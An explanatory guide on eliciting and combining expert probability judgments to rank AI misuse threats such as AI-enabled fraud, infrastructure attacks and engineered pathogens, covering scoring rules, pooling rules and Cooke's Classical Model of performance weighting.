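# How to elicit and combine expert judgment when ranking AI misuse threats

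## What experts are asked when AI threats are ranked

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining judgments, usually probabilities or ranges, from chosen people. It is most useful when there are too few past events to estimate from. Governments, AI developers and researchers now use it to decide which misuses of artificial intelligence to work on first. A panel of specialists judges how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do. The organisers then combine the answers into a ranking, which can guide decisions about money, staff and safety testing.

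An AI misuse threat is a harm that someone could deliberately cause with the help of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, separates these threats from malfunctions, where the system goes wrong, and from the side effects of wide deployment. Fraud, attacks on infrastructure and engineered pathogens are all misuse threats, but the evidence behind them varies greatly.

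AI-enabled fraud leaves records because some victims complain. Criminals clone the voice of an executive or a relative and talk the victim into transferring money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That was about 2 percent of all complaints. The FBI warned that the true figure could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Embarrassment also keeps some victims from reporting. Even so, the count is updated every year.

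Attacks on infrastructure are harder to count. In August 2026, US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were aiming AI-generated scripts at Siemens controllers, the kind of device that runs pumps in water and energy plants (Greig 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The same month, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones 2026) described a spree of attacks on American water systems in which Iran-linked groups were suspected. A tally of such incidents cannot isolate AI's contribution, since a rise in recorded attacks may also come from better detection.

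Experts have very few past attacks from which to estimate the risk of an engineered pathogen. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone (five people). *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. No terrorist has yet started an epidemic, which limits how high the yearly risk could plausibly be, but only loosely. If the chance of a deliberate epidemic were 0.3 percent a year, there would be an 88 percent chance of seeing none in the 43 years from 1972 to 2014. If it were 1.5 percent a year, five times as high, there would still be a 52 percent chance of seeing none. The record is consistent with both figures, so choosing between them takes judgment.

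### The parts of a threat estimate

Before a panel can rank AI misuse threats, its organisers have to turn each one into a specific question. The question needs a scenario (who attacks what, and how), a period in which the attack must happen, and a harm threshold that decides whether an event counts. The experts then estimate the likelihood of an event above the threshold within that period, and its severity, which is the size of the harm if it happens. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, reach or damage from using AI. Estimating it takes two estimates, one with the AI capability and a baseline without it.

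Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's estimate as 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled a similar-sounding threat and estimated 0.15 percent, rising to 1.0 percent. The two pairs of figures are answers to different questions.

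| Part | Williams and colleagues | Righetti |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Human-caused epidemic | Epidemic from a virus engineered by one to five people acting alone |
| Period | The year 2028 | One year |
| Harm threshold | More than 100,000 deaths | More than 10,000 excess deaths within three years |
| Baseline likelihood | 0.3% | 0.15% (range 0.02% to 1.4%) |
| Severity | Any toll above the threshold | 100,000 to 10 million deaths |
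| AI capability assumed | Matches top virologists on a troubleshooting test | Lets a further 10% of science graduates build an influenza-like virus, and helps plan the attack |
| Likelihood with AI | 1.5% | 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%) |

Righetti's lower threshold should raise the probability, and the restriction to lone attackers should lower it. So readers can't tell from the figures of 0.3 and 0.15 percent alone whether the two sources disagree.

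Public statements about AI threats often leave most of these parts out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says, "A major, AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years." That may well be right, but it gives no death toll or end date, and "may be possible" could mean a chance of one in ten thousand or one in two. Knowing that an expert agrees with the statement therefore wouldn't help rank the threat.

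For attacks that criminals repeat, it helps to split the estimate further. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build theirs from four factors, which in simplified form multiply together:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They estimate the factors first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then for attackers who have it. AI can change any of the four factors. If it raises the chance of success from 25 to 35 percent, expected harm grows by 40 percent. If it lets each group make twice as many attempts, expected harm doubles even if no one becomes more skilled.

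The ranking of two threats can reverse depending on whether uplift is measured in percentage points or as a multiple. A rise from 25 to 35 percent is ten percentage points, while the epidemic estimate of Williams and colleagues rises by only 1.2 points. But the epidemic risk is multiplied by five and the other risk by only 1.4. A panel asked to rank threats "by uplift" needs to know which measure its organisers mean.

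Severity is hard to compare across threats because fraud is measured in dollars and epidemics in deaths. Righetti estimates that AI uplift in the lone-attacker scenario would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion. That ranks the epidemic about a hundred times higher than fraud, for which the FBI counts $893 million, although the fraud losses have already occurred and the epidemic is hypothetical. The comparison is rough because the FBI counts only reported losses and Righetti assumes a future AI capability with no new safeguards. The ranking also depends heavily on a probability near 1 percent that no record can confirm, and for which Righetti gives a range of 0.15 to 13 percent.

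When a question leaves a detail unspecified, each expert makes their own assumption about it without saying so. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found this in a pilot study reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, a criminal group uses phishing to get into a large company, installs malware and steals data or money. The panel estimated only one step, the chance that the group would succeed in creating the malware using a language model whose hardest solvable task is a given hacking exercise. The organisers gave the panel a baseline of 25 percent for the same group without a model.

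Although the question sounds precise, participants asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or just once. Someone who pictures a well-defended firm and an unreliable model is estimating a different quantity from someone who pictures a poorly defended firm and a reliable model, and the average of their answers estimates neither. Only seven people answered for every exercise, and the organisers had to discard the answers of two participants who, as later conversations confirmed, had misread the question. The remaining answers put the chance of success at 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time.

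### Probabilities, ranges and scores

A probability in such a survey expresses a degree of belief. Neither a year without an epidemic nor a single epidemic would refute a forecast of 1.5 percent. A person's forecasts have to be tested by checking many of them together. About one in five of the events they give a 20 percent chance should happen.

For quantities, such as next year's losses to AI fraud, experts usually give a range. In a 5/50/95 range, the expert names three values that they believe the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. The expert is therefore 90 percent confident that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Murray, Barrett and colleagues use a variant in which experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and then state how sure they are that the truth lies between the bounds.

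They chose that format to reduce overconfidence, which here means giving ranges that are too narrow. If a person gives 90 percent ranges for twenty quantities, about eighteen of the ranges should contain the true value. If only ten do, the person is overconfident, however much they know about the subject. Organisers can run this check on calibration questions, whose answers they know or soon will, but not yet on the target questions the panel exists to answer.

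Some ranges can never be checked this way. Righetti's range of 0.02 to 1.4 percent is for a yearly probability, which cannot be measured directly. We can observe only whether an epidemic occurs in a given year.

For yes-or-no events a common yardstick is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores

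- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. If the score used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, anyone who believed the chance was below one half, as panelists usually would for a rare catastrophe, would do best to report zero.

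Even a proper scoring rule has trouble separating good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. Suppose one forecaster gives an epidemic a 0.3 percent chance this year, another gives it 1.5 percent, and no epidemic occurs. Their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.000225, which are practically the same, though one forecaster thought an epidemic five times as likely. Righetti cites JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, on the same problem that checking predictions of rare events against the past yields little signal.

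### Three meanings of a reliable ranking

People may mean different things when they call a threat ranking reliable. One is repeatability, which means that the same panel, asked again with no new information, would produce the same order. The malware pilot allows a related test, because the organisers split the panel into two groups and gave both the same materials. On the fourth of five exercises, the final estimates were 55, 60 and 60 percent in one group, and 33 and 33 percent in the other. The higher group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a great deal. The lower group thought real malware work was far messier than a hacking exercise. Because the groups had different members, the gap mixes personal opinion with the effect of the conversation, but it does suggest that a threat's rank can depend heavily on who is in the group.

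Reliability can also mean accuracy, or how well the probabilities match outcomes. This mostly can't be checked for the gravest threats, but parts of a question can sometimes be checked early. Most participants in the study by Williams and colleagues thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. So the condition attached to the panel's 1.5 percent figure for the epidemic already held, years earlier than most of the panel expected, though this does not show that the figure itself is wrong.

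Rankings are also subject to sampling error, because a panel includes only a few of the many experts the organisers could have invited. A ranking is robust if another panel drawn from the same pool would reproduce it. For example, if five experts give threat X probabilities of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 percent, and threat Y probabilities of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 percent, X ranks higher, with an average of 3 percent to Y's 2.4 percent. Without the fifth expert, Y would rank higher, with 2.25 percent to X's 1.5 percent. A rank interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of positions a threat could plausibly hold, given the size of the panel and the spread of its answers.

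A ranking can have one of these properties without the others. A panel may give the same wrong numbers every year, and a survey of thousands of people can measure the order of average opinion very precisely even when that opinion is wrong.

Specialists disagree about how best to elicit and combine expert judgments. The simplest proposal is to average everyone's answers with equal weight, so that individual errors partly cancel. Advocates of performance weighting would give more weight to people who did better on calibration questions. Supporters of structured discussion want experts to exchange reasons before they settle on final estimates. Specialists also disagree about whether the panel should consist of domain experts, such as virologists and malware analysts, or superforecasters, who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some critics argue that such estimates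 should not be used to rank deliberate attacks at all, because attackers adapt to what defenders do.

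## The case for averaging everyone equally

Averaging many people's answers goes back at least to 1906, when Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) retell the story in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of forecasting research, and conclude that simple combinations are hard to beat. Clemen and Winkler (1999) address the same problem for risk analysis in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*.

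People who favour equal weighting argue that averaging cancels errors, and that any scheme for weighting experts unequally adds errors of its own. They also point out that nobody on the panel has to be told their judgment counts for less.

### How errors cancel

Suppose three experts estimate next year's reported losses to AI fraud at $0.9 billion, $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion, and the true figure turns out to be $1.1 billion. Their average is 1.3, so its squared error is 0.04. The experts' own squared errors are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.18. The difference of 0.14 is exactly the spread of their opinions, meaning the average squared distance of the three estimates from their mean. The same relation holds for any set of estimates and any true value:

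squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − spread of their answers

Each expert's error is the difference between their estimate and the group average, plus the difference between the group average and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over the experts gives the identity, because differences from an average sum to zero and the cross term disappears. Krogh and Vedelsby derived the identity for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, and Page, of the University of Michigan, teaches it as the "Diversity Prediction Theorem".

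Because the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the experts. This doesn't require the experts to be independent, unbiased or even competent. It also holds for probabilities scored with the Brier score, which is a squared error.

However, the guarantee only compares the group with its average member, and in the fraud example the second expert beat the group. Disagreement is also not useful in itself. If a fourth expert guesses $5 billion, the spread rises from 0.14 to 2.67, but the squared error of the average also rises, from 0.04 to 1.27. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* rejects the idea that the identity is an argument for modesty, meaning giving up one's own view for the average one. That seems right, because people with good reason to think they know more than the average member can accept the identity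 and still keep their own view.

A group can also be more accurate than its members and still predict poorly. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, reanalysed a sports betting experiment in which researchers had deliberately increased participants' bias. The crowd's predictions were not particularly accurate, but they were still better than individuals' predictions.

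The identity's one use when nobody knows the truth is to set a minimum for the members' error. Their average squared error is at least as large as their spread, which organisers can calculate at once. In the malware pilot's fourth exercise, where the two groups ended far apart, the root-mean-square error of the five final estimates is at least 12.5 percentage points, whatever the true figure is. Close agreement doesn't show that the error is small, because people can agree on a wrong answer.

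How much a panel gains from extra members depends on how far they share their errors. Page gives the expected squared error of an average of n people as

bias² + variance ÷ n + covariance × (n − 1) ÷ n

Here the bias is the average error that the group has in common, the variance is the typical scatter of one person's answers, and the covariance measures how much two people's errors move together. If unbiased experts each have a variance of 1 and their errors are unrelated, the average of ten experts' answers has an expected squared error of 0.1. If the covariance is 0.5, that error is 0.55 with ten experts and still 0.505 with a hundred.

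Panels on AI threats probably resemble the second case, because there are few incidents to study and members have read many of the same reports. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, calls the result shared information bias and notes that it does not shrink as the crowd grows. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that the best person to add can be someone less skilled whose errors differ from everyone else's. An epidemic panel of ten virologists might therefore gain more from an investigator who has worked on terrorist cases than from an eleventh virologist.

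Rilling proposes a correction that needs no track records. Each judge gives an estimate and predicts the average estimate of the others, and the organisers take three times the average estimate minus twice the average prediction. In data from twelve experiments, on subjects from calorie counts to basketball, this beat the simple mean every time. But it can fail for rare events. If a panel's average estimate is 0.5 percent and its members expect the others to say 1 percent, the formula gives minus 0.5 percent. Rilling replaces such values with the nearest valid one, here zero, which is not a credible probability for an event such as an epidemic.

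### Weights have errors too

A plain average of expert judgments often does as well as or better than an average that uses weights estimated from past performance. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because giving better experts more weight should help. Wang and colleagues report that a simple equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series in the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 data series.

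Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in the weights. The standard theory treats the best weights as known, but in practice someone has to estimate them from limited data. When two forecasts are combined using estimated weights that are independent of them, the estimation increases the variance of the combined forecast by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts.

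Small errors in estimating the weights can cancel the benefit of unequal weighting. Suppose two unbiased experts have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a combined variance of 0.6, compared with 0.625 for equal weights. If the estimated weight is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimation error adds 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.025 to the variance, which makes the two methods equally accurate. If the standard deviation is larger, equal weighting is better.

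The result reverses when experts differ greatly in accuracy. If their variances are 1 and 9, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.9 with the best weights and 2.5 with equal weights, so equal weighting is worse than using the better expert alone. The standard deviation of the estimated weight would now have to reach 0.4 before equal weighting did as well. Estimation error is therefore a strong argument for equal weighting when panel members have similar ability, but a weak one when a few members are very good.

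There are also reasons to discount the evidence from competitions somewhat. Most of it concerns statistical models that forecast economic or business series, with many past outcomes to learn from. AI threat panels have far fewer past outcomes, which makes weights noisier, but people may also differ in skill more than models do. Many of the comparisons are also near ties. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that variability in the underlying models can easily obscure the effect of different weights, so a test may fail to detect a real advantage.

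Equal weighting also has practical advantages. A malware analyst who learns that her answers counted a tenth as much as a colleague's may decline the next invitation. A government department that used unequal weights would have to defend them to every agency that sent an expert. With equal weights, anyone can recompute the result from the list of answers, and the organisers don't need to write calibration questions. These are good reasons to prefer equal weighting if the two methods are similarly accurate, but they don't justify a large loss of accuracy on threats that could kill thousands of people.

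### Four ways to treat everyone the same

"Averaging everyone equally" can mean several calculations. The linear pool with equal weights adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of experts. The median is the middle answer, or the midpoint of the middle two. The geometric mean of odds uses the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 1 percent becomes 1 to 99. It multiplies the odds of n experts together and takes the nth root, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds (log-odds). Extremizing multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than one, which moves the result away from 50 percent.

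For ordinary questions, the choice of pooling rule may make little difference. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, combine one report of 30 percent with another of 80 percent. The linear pool gives 55 percent, the geometric mean of odds gives 57 percent, and extremizing by a factor of two gives 63 percent. They prove that for any two reports these three rules fall on the same side of 50 percent, so someone who only wants a yes or a no would get the same answer from each.

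Rare catastrophes are different. Suppose four experts each give threat X a 1 percent chance, but give threat Y chances of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 10 percent.

| Rule | What it assumes | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | One of the experts has the right picture, and nobody knows which | 1% | 2.6% |
| Median | An extreme answer is more likely a mistake than a discovery | 1% | 0.15% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Experts see much the same evidence, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low | 1% | 0.22% |
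| Extremizing, by a factor of 1.5 | Experts hold separate evidence and started from even odds | 0.10% | 0.01% |

The linear pool ranks Y first and the other rules rank X first, even though the experts' answers and weights are the same. So the choice of averaging rule can decide how rare catastrophes are ranked.

The rules rank X and Y differently because they are sensitive to different experts' answers. In the linear pool, the fourth expert supplies 97 percent of Y's total, and Y stays ahead of X as long as that expert's answer is above 3.69 percent. With the geometric mean of odds, Y would come first only if the fourth expert's answer were above 98 percent. With the median, no answer from that expert would put Y first.

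Low answers have the opposite effect. If the first expert lowers their answer for Y from 0.01 to 0.0001 percent, the linear pool hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds drops from 0.22 to 0.07 percent. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes this sensitivity near zero as a general property of geometric pooling and says linear pooling tends to preserve disagreement.

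The best argument for the linear pool is that experts may disagree in the way it assumes. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging is correct when the reports describe alternative cases, only one of which applies, and the weights are the chances of each case. On engineered pathogens, one expert may think that hands-on laboratory skill will stop nearly every attacker, and another that AI has removed that obstacle. Someone who gives each of the four experts an equal chance of being right should put Y at 2.6 percent, even though three of them think it far less likely. The expected harm from a threat is proportional to its probability, so 2.6 percent is also the figure to use when dividing a budget. Y stays ahead of X as long as the fourth expert has more than about a 9 percent chance of being right and the other three split the rest evenly.

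The guarantee about squared error also holds for the linear pool. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that it does not extend to averages of log-odds. The guarantee is of little use here, because Brier scores barely distinguish good forecasts of rare events from bad ones.

The case for the median is that lone high answers are often mistakes. Two participants in the malware pilot had misread the question, and a misplaced decimal point would turn 1 percent into 10. Comparisons on everyday questions don't settle whether the mean or the median is better. Wang and colleagues find little consensus on which forecasts better. In Rilling's twelve experiments, the mean had the smaller error in ten, the median had the smaller error in one, and they tied in one. Most of the differences were small. None of the experiments covered events as rare as Y, where the rules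 differ most.

It would be better to find out why the fourth expert said 10 percent than to rely on a formula. If the organisers can't find out, they should at least publish the individual answers or the results under more than one rule. The epidemic estimates from Williams and colleagues, for example, are medians, so they don't show how high the most worried experts' estimates were.

Extremizing has a good record in forecasting tournaments, according to Tammet and colleagues, and the idea behind it is sound. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) explains that if experts hold independent evidence, their contributions to the log-odds should be added, because averaging understates what they jointly know. But the starting probability should count only once. Suppose an attack has a background chance of 0.1 percent a year, and two experts each have separate evidence that multiplies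 the odds by ten. Each reports about 1 percent. Someone with both pieces of evidence would say about 9 percent, but extremizing by a factor of two gives 0.01 percent. Extremizing moves the answer in the wrong direction because it treats 1 percent as evidence against the attack, even though both experts' evidence raised the odds.

Applying the same factor to every threat keeps the probabilities in the same order as the geometric mean of odds. It can still change a ranking by expected harm, because it shrinks small probabilities by a larger proportion than moderate ones.

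### Averaging ranges

When experts give ranges for a quantity, many organisers average the bottom ends, the middles and the top ends separately. This method is called quantile averaging, or averaging percentiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) uses a simple example to show the problem with it. One expert is 90 percent confident that the answer lies in [0, 1], and another is 90 percent confident that it lies in [10, 11]. Averaging the ends gives [5, 6], which is as narrow as the original ranges but covers values that both experts considered very unlikely.

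A linear pool averages the probabilities instead. Each expert gives at most a 10 percent chance to everything outside their own range, and if that is split evenly between the two sides, the pool gives [5, 6] at most a 5 percent chance. The pool's 90 percent range runs from near 0 to near 11, which is wide because the experts disagree widely. Geometric pooling has a problem similar to that of quantile averaging. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of methods for clinical trials, notes that geometric pooling can put high probability between experts whose distributions barely overlap.

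Some statisticians defend quantile averaging because the linear pool can be too wide. Its variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the spread of their means, so even well-calibrated experts who disagree produce an underconfident pool. But if the experts are overconfident, the extra width helps correct for that. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the ranges produced by quantile averaging failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5 percent level in 18 of 33 professional studies. That favours the linear pool unless the organisers have evidence that their experts' ranges are already wide enough.

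The choice matters even to someone who only wants a single best estimate. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their equally weighted linear pool was close to the true number, 200. A few very high answers can greatly raise an average of medians, while in the pool they only add some probability to the upper end.

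Cooke and colleagues compared the two methods on 570 questions from 49 studies. For each question, they divided the error from averaging the medians by the error from taking the median of the pooled distribution. The geometric mean of these ratios was 1.46, which means that pooling first cut the typical error by about a third, though they call it a 46 percent improvement. Weighting by performance did better still in their data, but a panel that keeps equal weights can get most of this gain by asking for ranges rather than best guesses and combining the distributions before taking the median.

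This method works for quantities such as fraud losses or deaths. It can't determine whether X or Y ranks higher, because for a yes-or-no event the linear pool is just the average of the stated probabilities. If the experts give ranges for the probability, the choice is again between the mean of the pooled distribution, which the fourth expert pulls upwards, and its median, which that expert barely affects.

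## The case for weighting experts by measured accuracy

Equal weighting loses little accuracy when panel members have similar ability, but a lot when a few are much better than the rest. Supporters of performance weighting say that large differences in ability are normal among experts, and that organisers can measure them before setting each expert's weight. Their main method is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology introduced in the late 1980s. It is named after classical statistics because organisers treat each expert as a hypothesis and test it against data.

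Most experts do badly on this test. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, analysed 33 studies in which 322 specialists gave ranges for quantities in their own fields. Nearly three quarters of the specialists scored below 0.05, whereas about one in twenty would have done so by chance if all of them had been well calibrated.

### From questions to weights

The procedure has six steps:

1. The organisers choose calibration questions from the experts' field.
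2. Each expert gives a 5/50/95 range for every calibration question and every target question.
3. When the organisers have the true values for the calibration questions, they give each expert a statistical accuracy score and an information score.
4. They give zero weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a threshold.
5. They weight the remaining experts in proportion to the product of the two scores.
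6. They combine the experts' distributions for the target questions in a linear pool with those weights.

Hanea and Nane (2021) write in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the best calibration questions ask for predictions in the same subject as the target questions, with answers due soon after the session. For a panel on vaccination rates in 2030, they suggest asking about figures that the World Health Organization will publish the following month. They treat past values from a neighbouring subject as a last resort.

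Each 5/50/95 range divides the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the expected shares of true values in these intervals, from lowest to highest, are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organisers count the shares s that actually occur over N calibration questions, and measure the mismatch as

I(s, p) = sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s ÷ p)

An interval that contains no true values adds zero. The mismatch is zero when the shares agree exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The expert's score is then

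statistical accuracy = chance that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I(s, p)

The chi-square distribution describes roughly how large 2N × I(s, p) would be through luck alone if the expert were perfectly calibrated. The score is therefore a p-value: the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large. Here are two experts who have each answered ten questions:

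| | Expected share | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth below the range | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Between lower end and median | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Between median and upper end | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Truth above the range | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 |
| I(s, p) | | 0.075 | 1.057 |
| 2N × I(s, p) | | 1.50 | 21.13 |
| Statistical accuracy | | 0.68 | 0.0001 |

Expert A's 90 percent ranges missed one true value in ten, which is the expected rate. Expert B's missed seven in ten. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as A about two times in three, but at least as badly as B only about once in ten thousand.

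The information score rewards narrow ranges. The organisers first set a background range that covers every expert's values, with an extra 10 percent at each end. If r is the share of the background range that each of the expert's four intervals takes up, the information score for one question is

I(p, r) = sum over the four intervals of p × ln(p ÷ r)

and the overall score is the average over all questions. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The truth plays no part in this, so the organisers can also calculate information for target questions. If answers differ by factors of many thousands, as estimates of deaths in an epidemic might, they usually apply the same formula to the logarithms.

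An expert who passes the threshold gets a weight proportional to

statistical accuracy × information

and the organisers rescale the weights to add up to one.

### Why a few experts get nearly all the weight

Suppose A has an information score of 0.55 and B has 1.15. Multiplying each by the expert's accuracy score gives about 0.38 for A and 0.0001 for B, so A would get more than 99.9 percent of the weight even without a threshold. B's ranges are half as wide as A's, but that only doubles B's information score, while B's misses make B's accuracy score about 7,000 times lower.

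The p-value falls quickly as misses accumulate. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a simpler test that counts only how many of ten true values fall outside the 90 percent ranges. The p-value is 0.07 for three or more misses, 0.01 for four or more and 0.002 for five or more. More questions widen the gap between good and bad experts' scores. If A and B had the same shares over twenty questions, the ratio of their accuracy scores would rise from about 7,000 to more than 100 million.

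On real panels, a few experts can score far better than the rest. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine experts answered thirteen calibration questions. The best scored 0.45, the second best 0.10, and the other seven below 0.001. The top two got weights of 65 and 35 percent, and the rest got none.

With ten questions, the scores can't separate good experts from very good ones. The highest possible score is 0.83, and Hanea and Nane show that the chi-square curve fits poorly with so few questions. They construct two experts who give identical ranges, but one gets four medians exactly right. Because a true value equal to the median counts as below it, this expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into the difference between two scores when both are above 0.05. Yet the weights are proportional to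 the scores, so the expert with four perfect medians would get about half as much weight as the other.

The panel of four experts who each gave threat X a 1 percent chance, and gave threat Y chances of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 10 percent, shows how much can depend on such differences. Suppose they are equally informative and have accuracy scores of 0.39, 0.68, 0.0001 and 0.31, in that order. X stays at 1 percent whatever the weights are, but Y does not:

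| Threshold | Experts who keep weight | Weights | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | First, second and fourth | 28%, 49%, 22% | 2.3% |
| 0.35 | First and second | 36%, 64% | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | Second | 100% | 0.1% |

Y ranks first if the fourth expert meets the threshold and second if not. The fourth expert's score of 0.31 could come from shares of (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1). If one of the two true values that fell below the expert's ranges had been just inside, the score would be 0.71, the highest on the panel. A threshold of 0.7 would then leave only the fourth expert, and Y would be at 10 percent. A small error on one unrelated quantity could therefore decide which threat ranks first.

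The example also uses experts' scores on range questions to weight their probabilities for yes-or-no events. Hanea and Nane say organisers shouldn't mix the two types of question, because skill at one may not transfer to the other. Cooke proposed a version for probabilities, but it needs many more calibration questions and few studies have used it. A threat panel using the standard method should ask about quantities, such as yearly losses or numbers of incidents.

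### Choosing the threshold

*Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) describes three ways to set the accuracy threshold below which an expert gets no weight. Organisers can fix it at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01. They can set it so low that every expert keeps some weight, which gives non-optimised weights. Or they can optimise it by trying each expert's accuracy score as the threshold and keeping the one that produces the pool with the highest product of accuracy and information on the calibration questions. Optimising usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

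Optimised weights can be global or item-specific. Global weights use each expert's average information score, so an expert has the same weight on every question. Item-specific weights use the expert's information score for each question. A virologist on an AI threat panel who gave wide ranges on malware and narrow ones on laboratory work would then count for less on malware and more on laboratory work. This only helps if experts know the limits of their knowledge. In the 33 studies, item-specific weighting usually did at least as well as global weighting. It gave all the weight to one expert in 13 studies, compared with 15 for global weighting.

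Organisers often have to explain to clients why most of the panel got zero weight. They usually answer that zero weight doesn't make an expert's knowledge worthless, since it may already be present in others' answers. Hanea and Nane add that every expert's values help set the background range. In a study of ice sheets and sea level, only two experts had any weight, but removing one of the unweighted experts from the panel lowered the pool's accuracy score from 0.7 to 0.3. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hanea and Nane themselves advise that a difference of this size means little.

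### Why honesty should pay

Experts who know that their scores determine their influence may be tempted to game them. Suppose someone believes that a percentage lies between 30 and 70, but reports 40 to 60 to look better informed. If they do this on every question, their information score rises from 0.55 to 1.15. But if their beliefs are roughly bell-shaped, they should expect about four of the ten true values to fall outside the narrower ranges. With two on each side, their accuracy score would be 0.10, and the product of the two scores would be about 0.12. An expert who gave honest ranges and missed only once, like A, would get 0.68 × 0.55, or about 0.38.

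Because the information score has no upper limit, an expert weighted by the product alone could in principle make up for very poor accuracy with extremely narrow ranges. The threshold prevents this by giving zero weight to any expert below it, however narrow their ranges are. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains that the threshold is there to make the weight an asymptotically strictly proper scoring rule, which means that over a long run of questions, experts maximise their expected weight only by stating the percentiles they really believe. Colson and Cooke note that their proof doesn't cover non-optimised weights.

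The same condition rules out the more obvious approach of searching directly for the weights that give the pool the best score. Cooke and Goossens (2008) report in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* that these weights generally don't reflect how well individuals performed. In a study of property rents, the best-scoring pool would have left out a portfolio manager with an accuracy of 0.15 and included one with 0.02. Experts can't be expected to answer honestly if performing better may reduce their weight.

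With ten questions, however, only the information score discourages excessive caution. An expert whose ranges are so wide that they contain every true value, with half the values on each side of the median, still gets an accuracy score of 0.55. It would take about a hundred questions to bring that score down to 0.0001.

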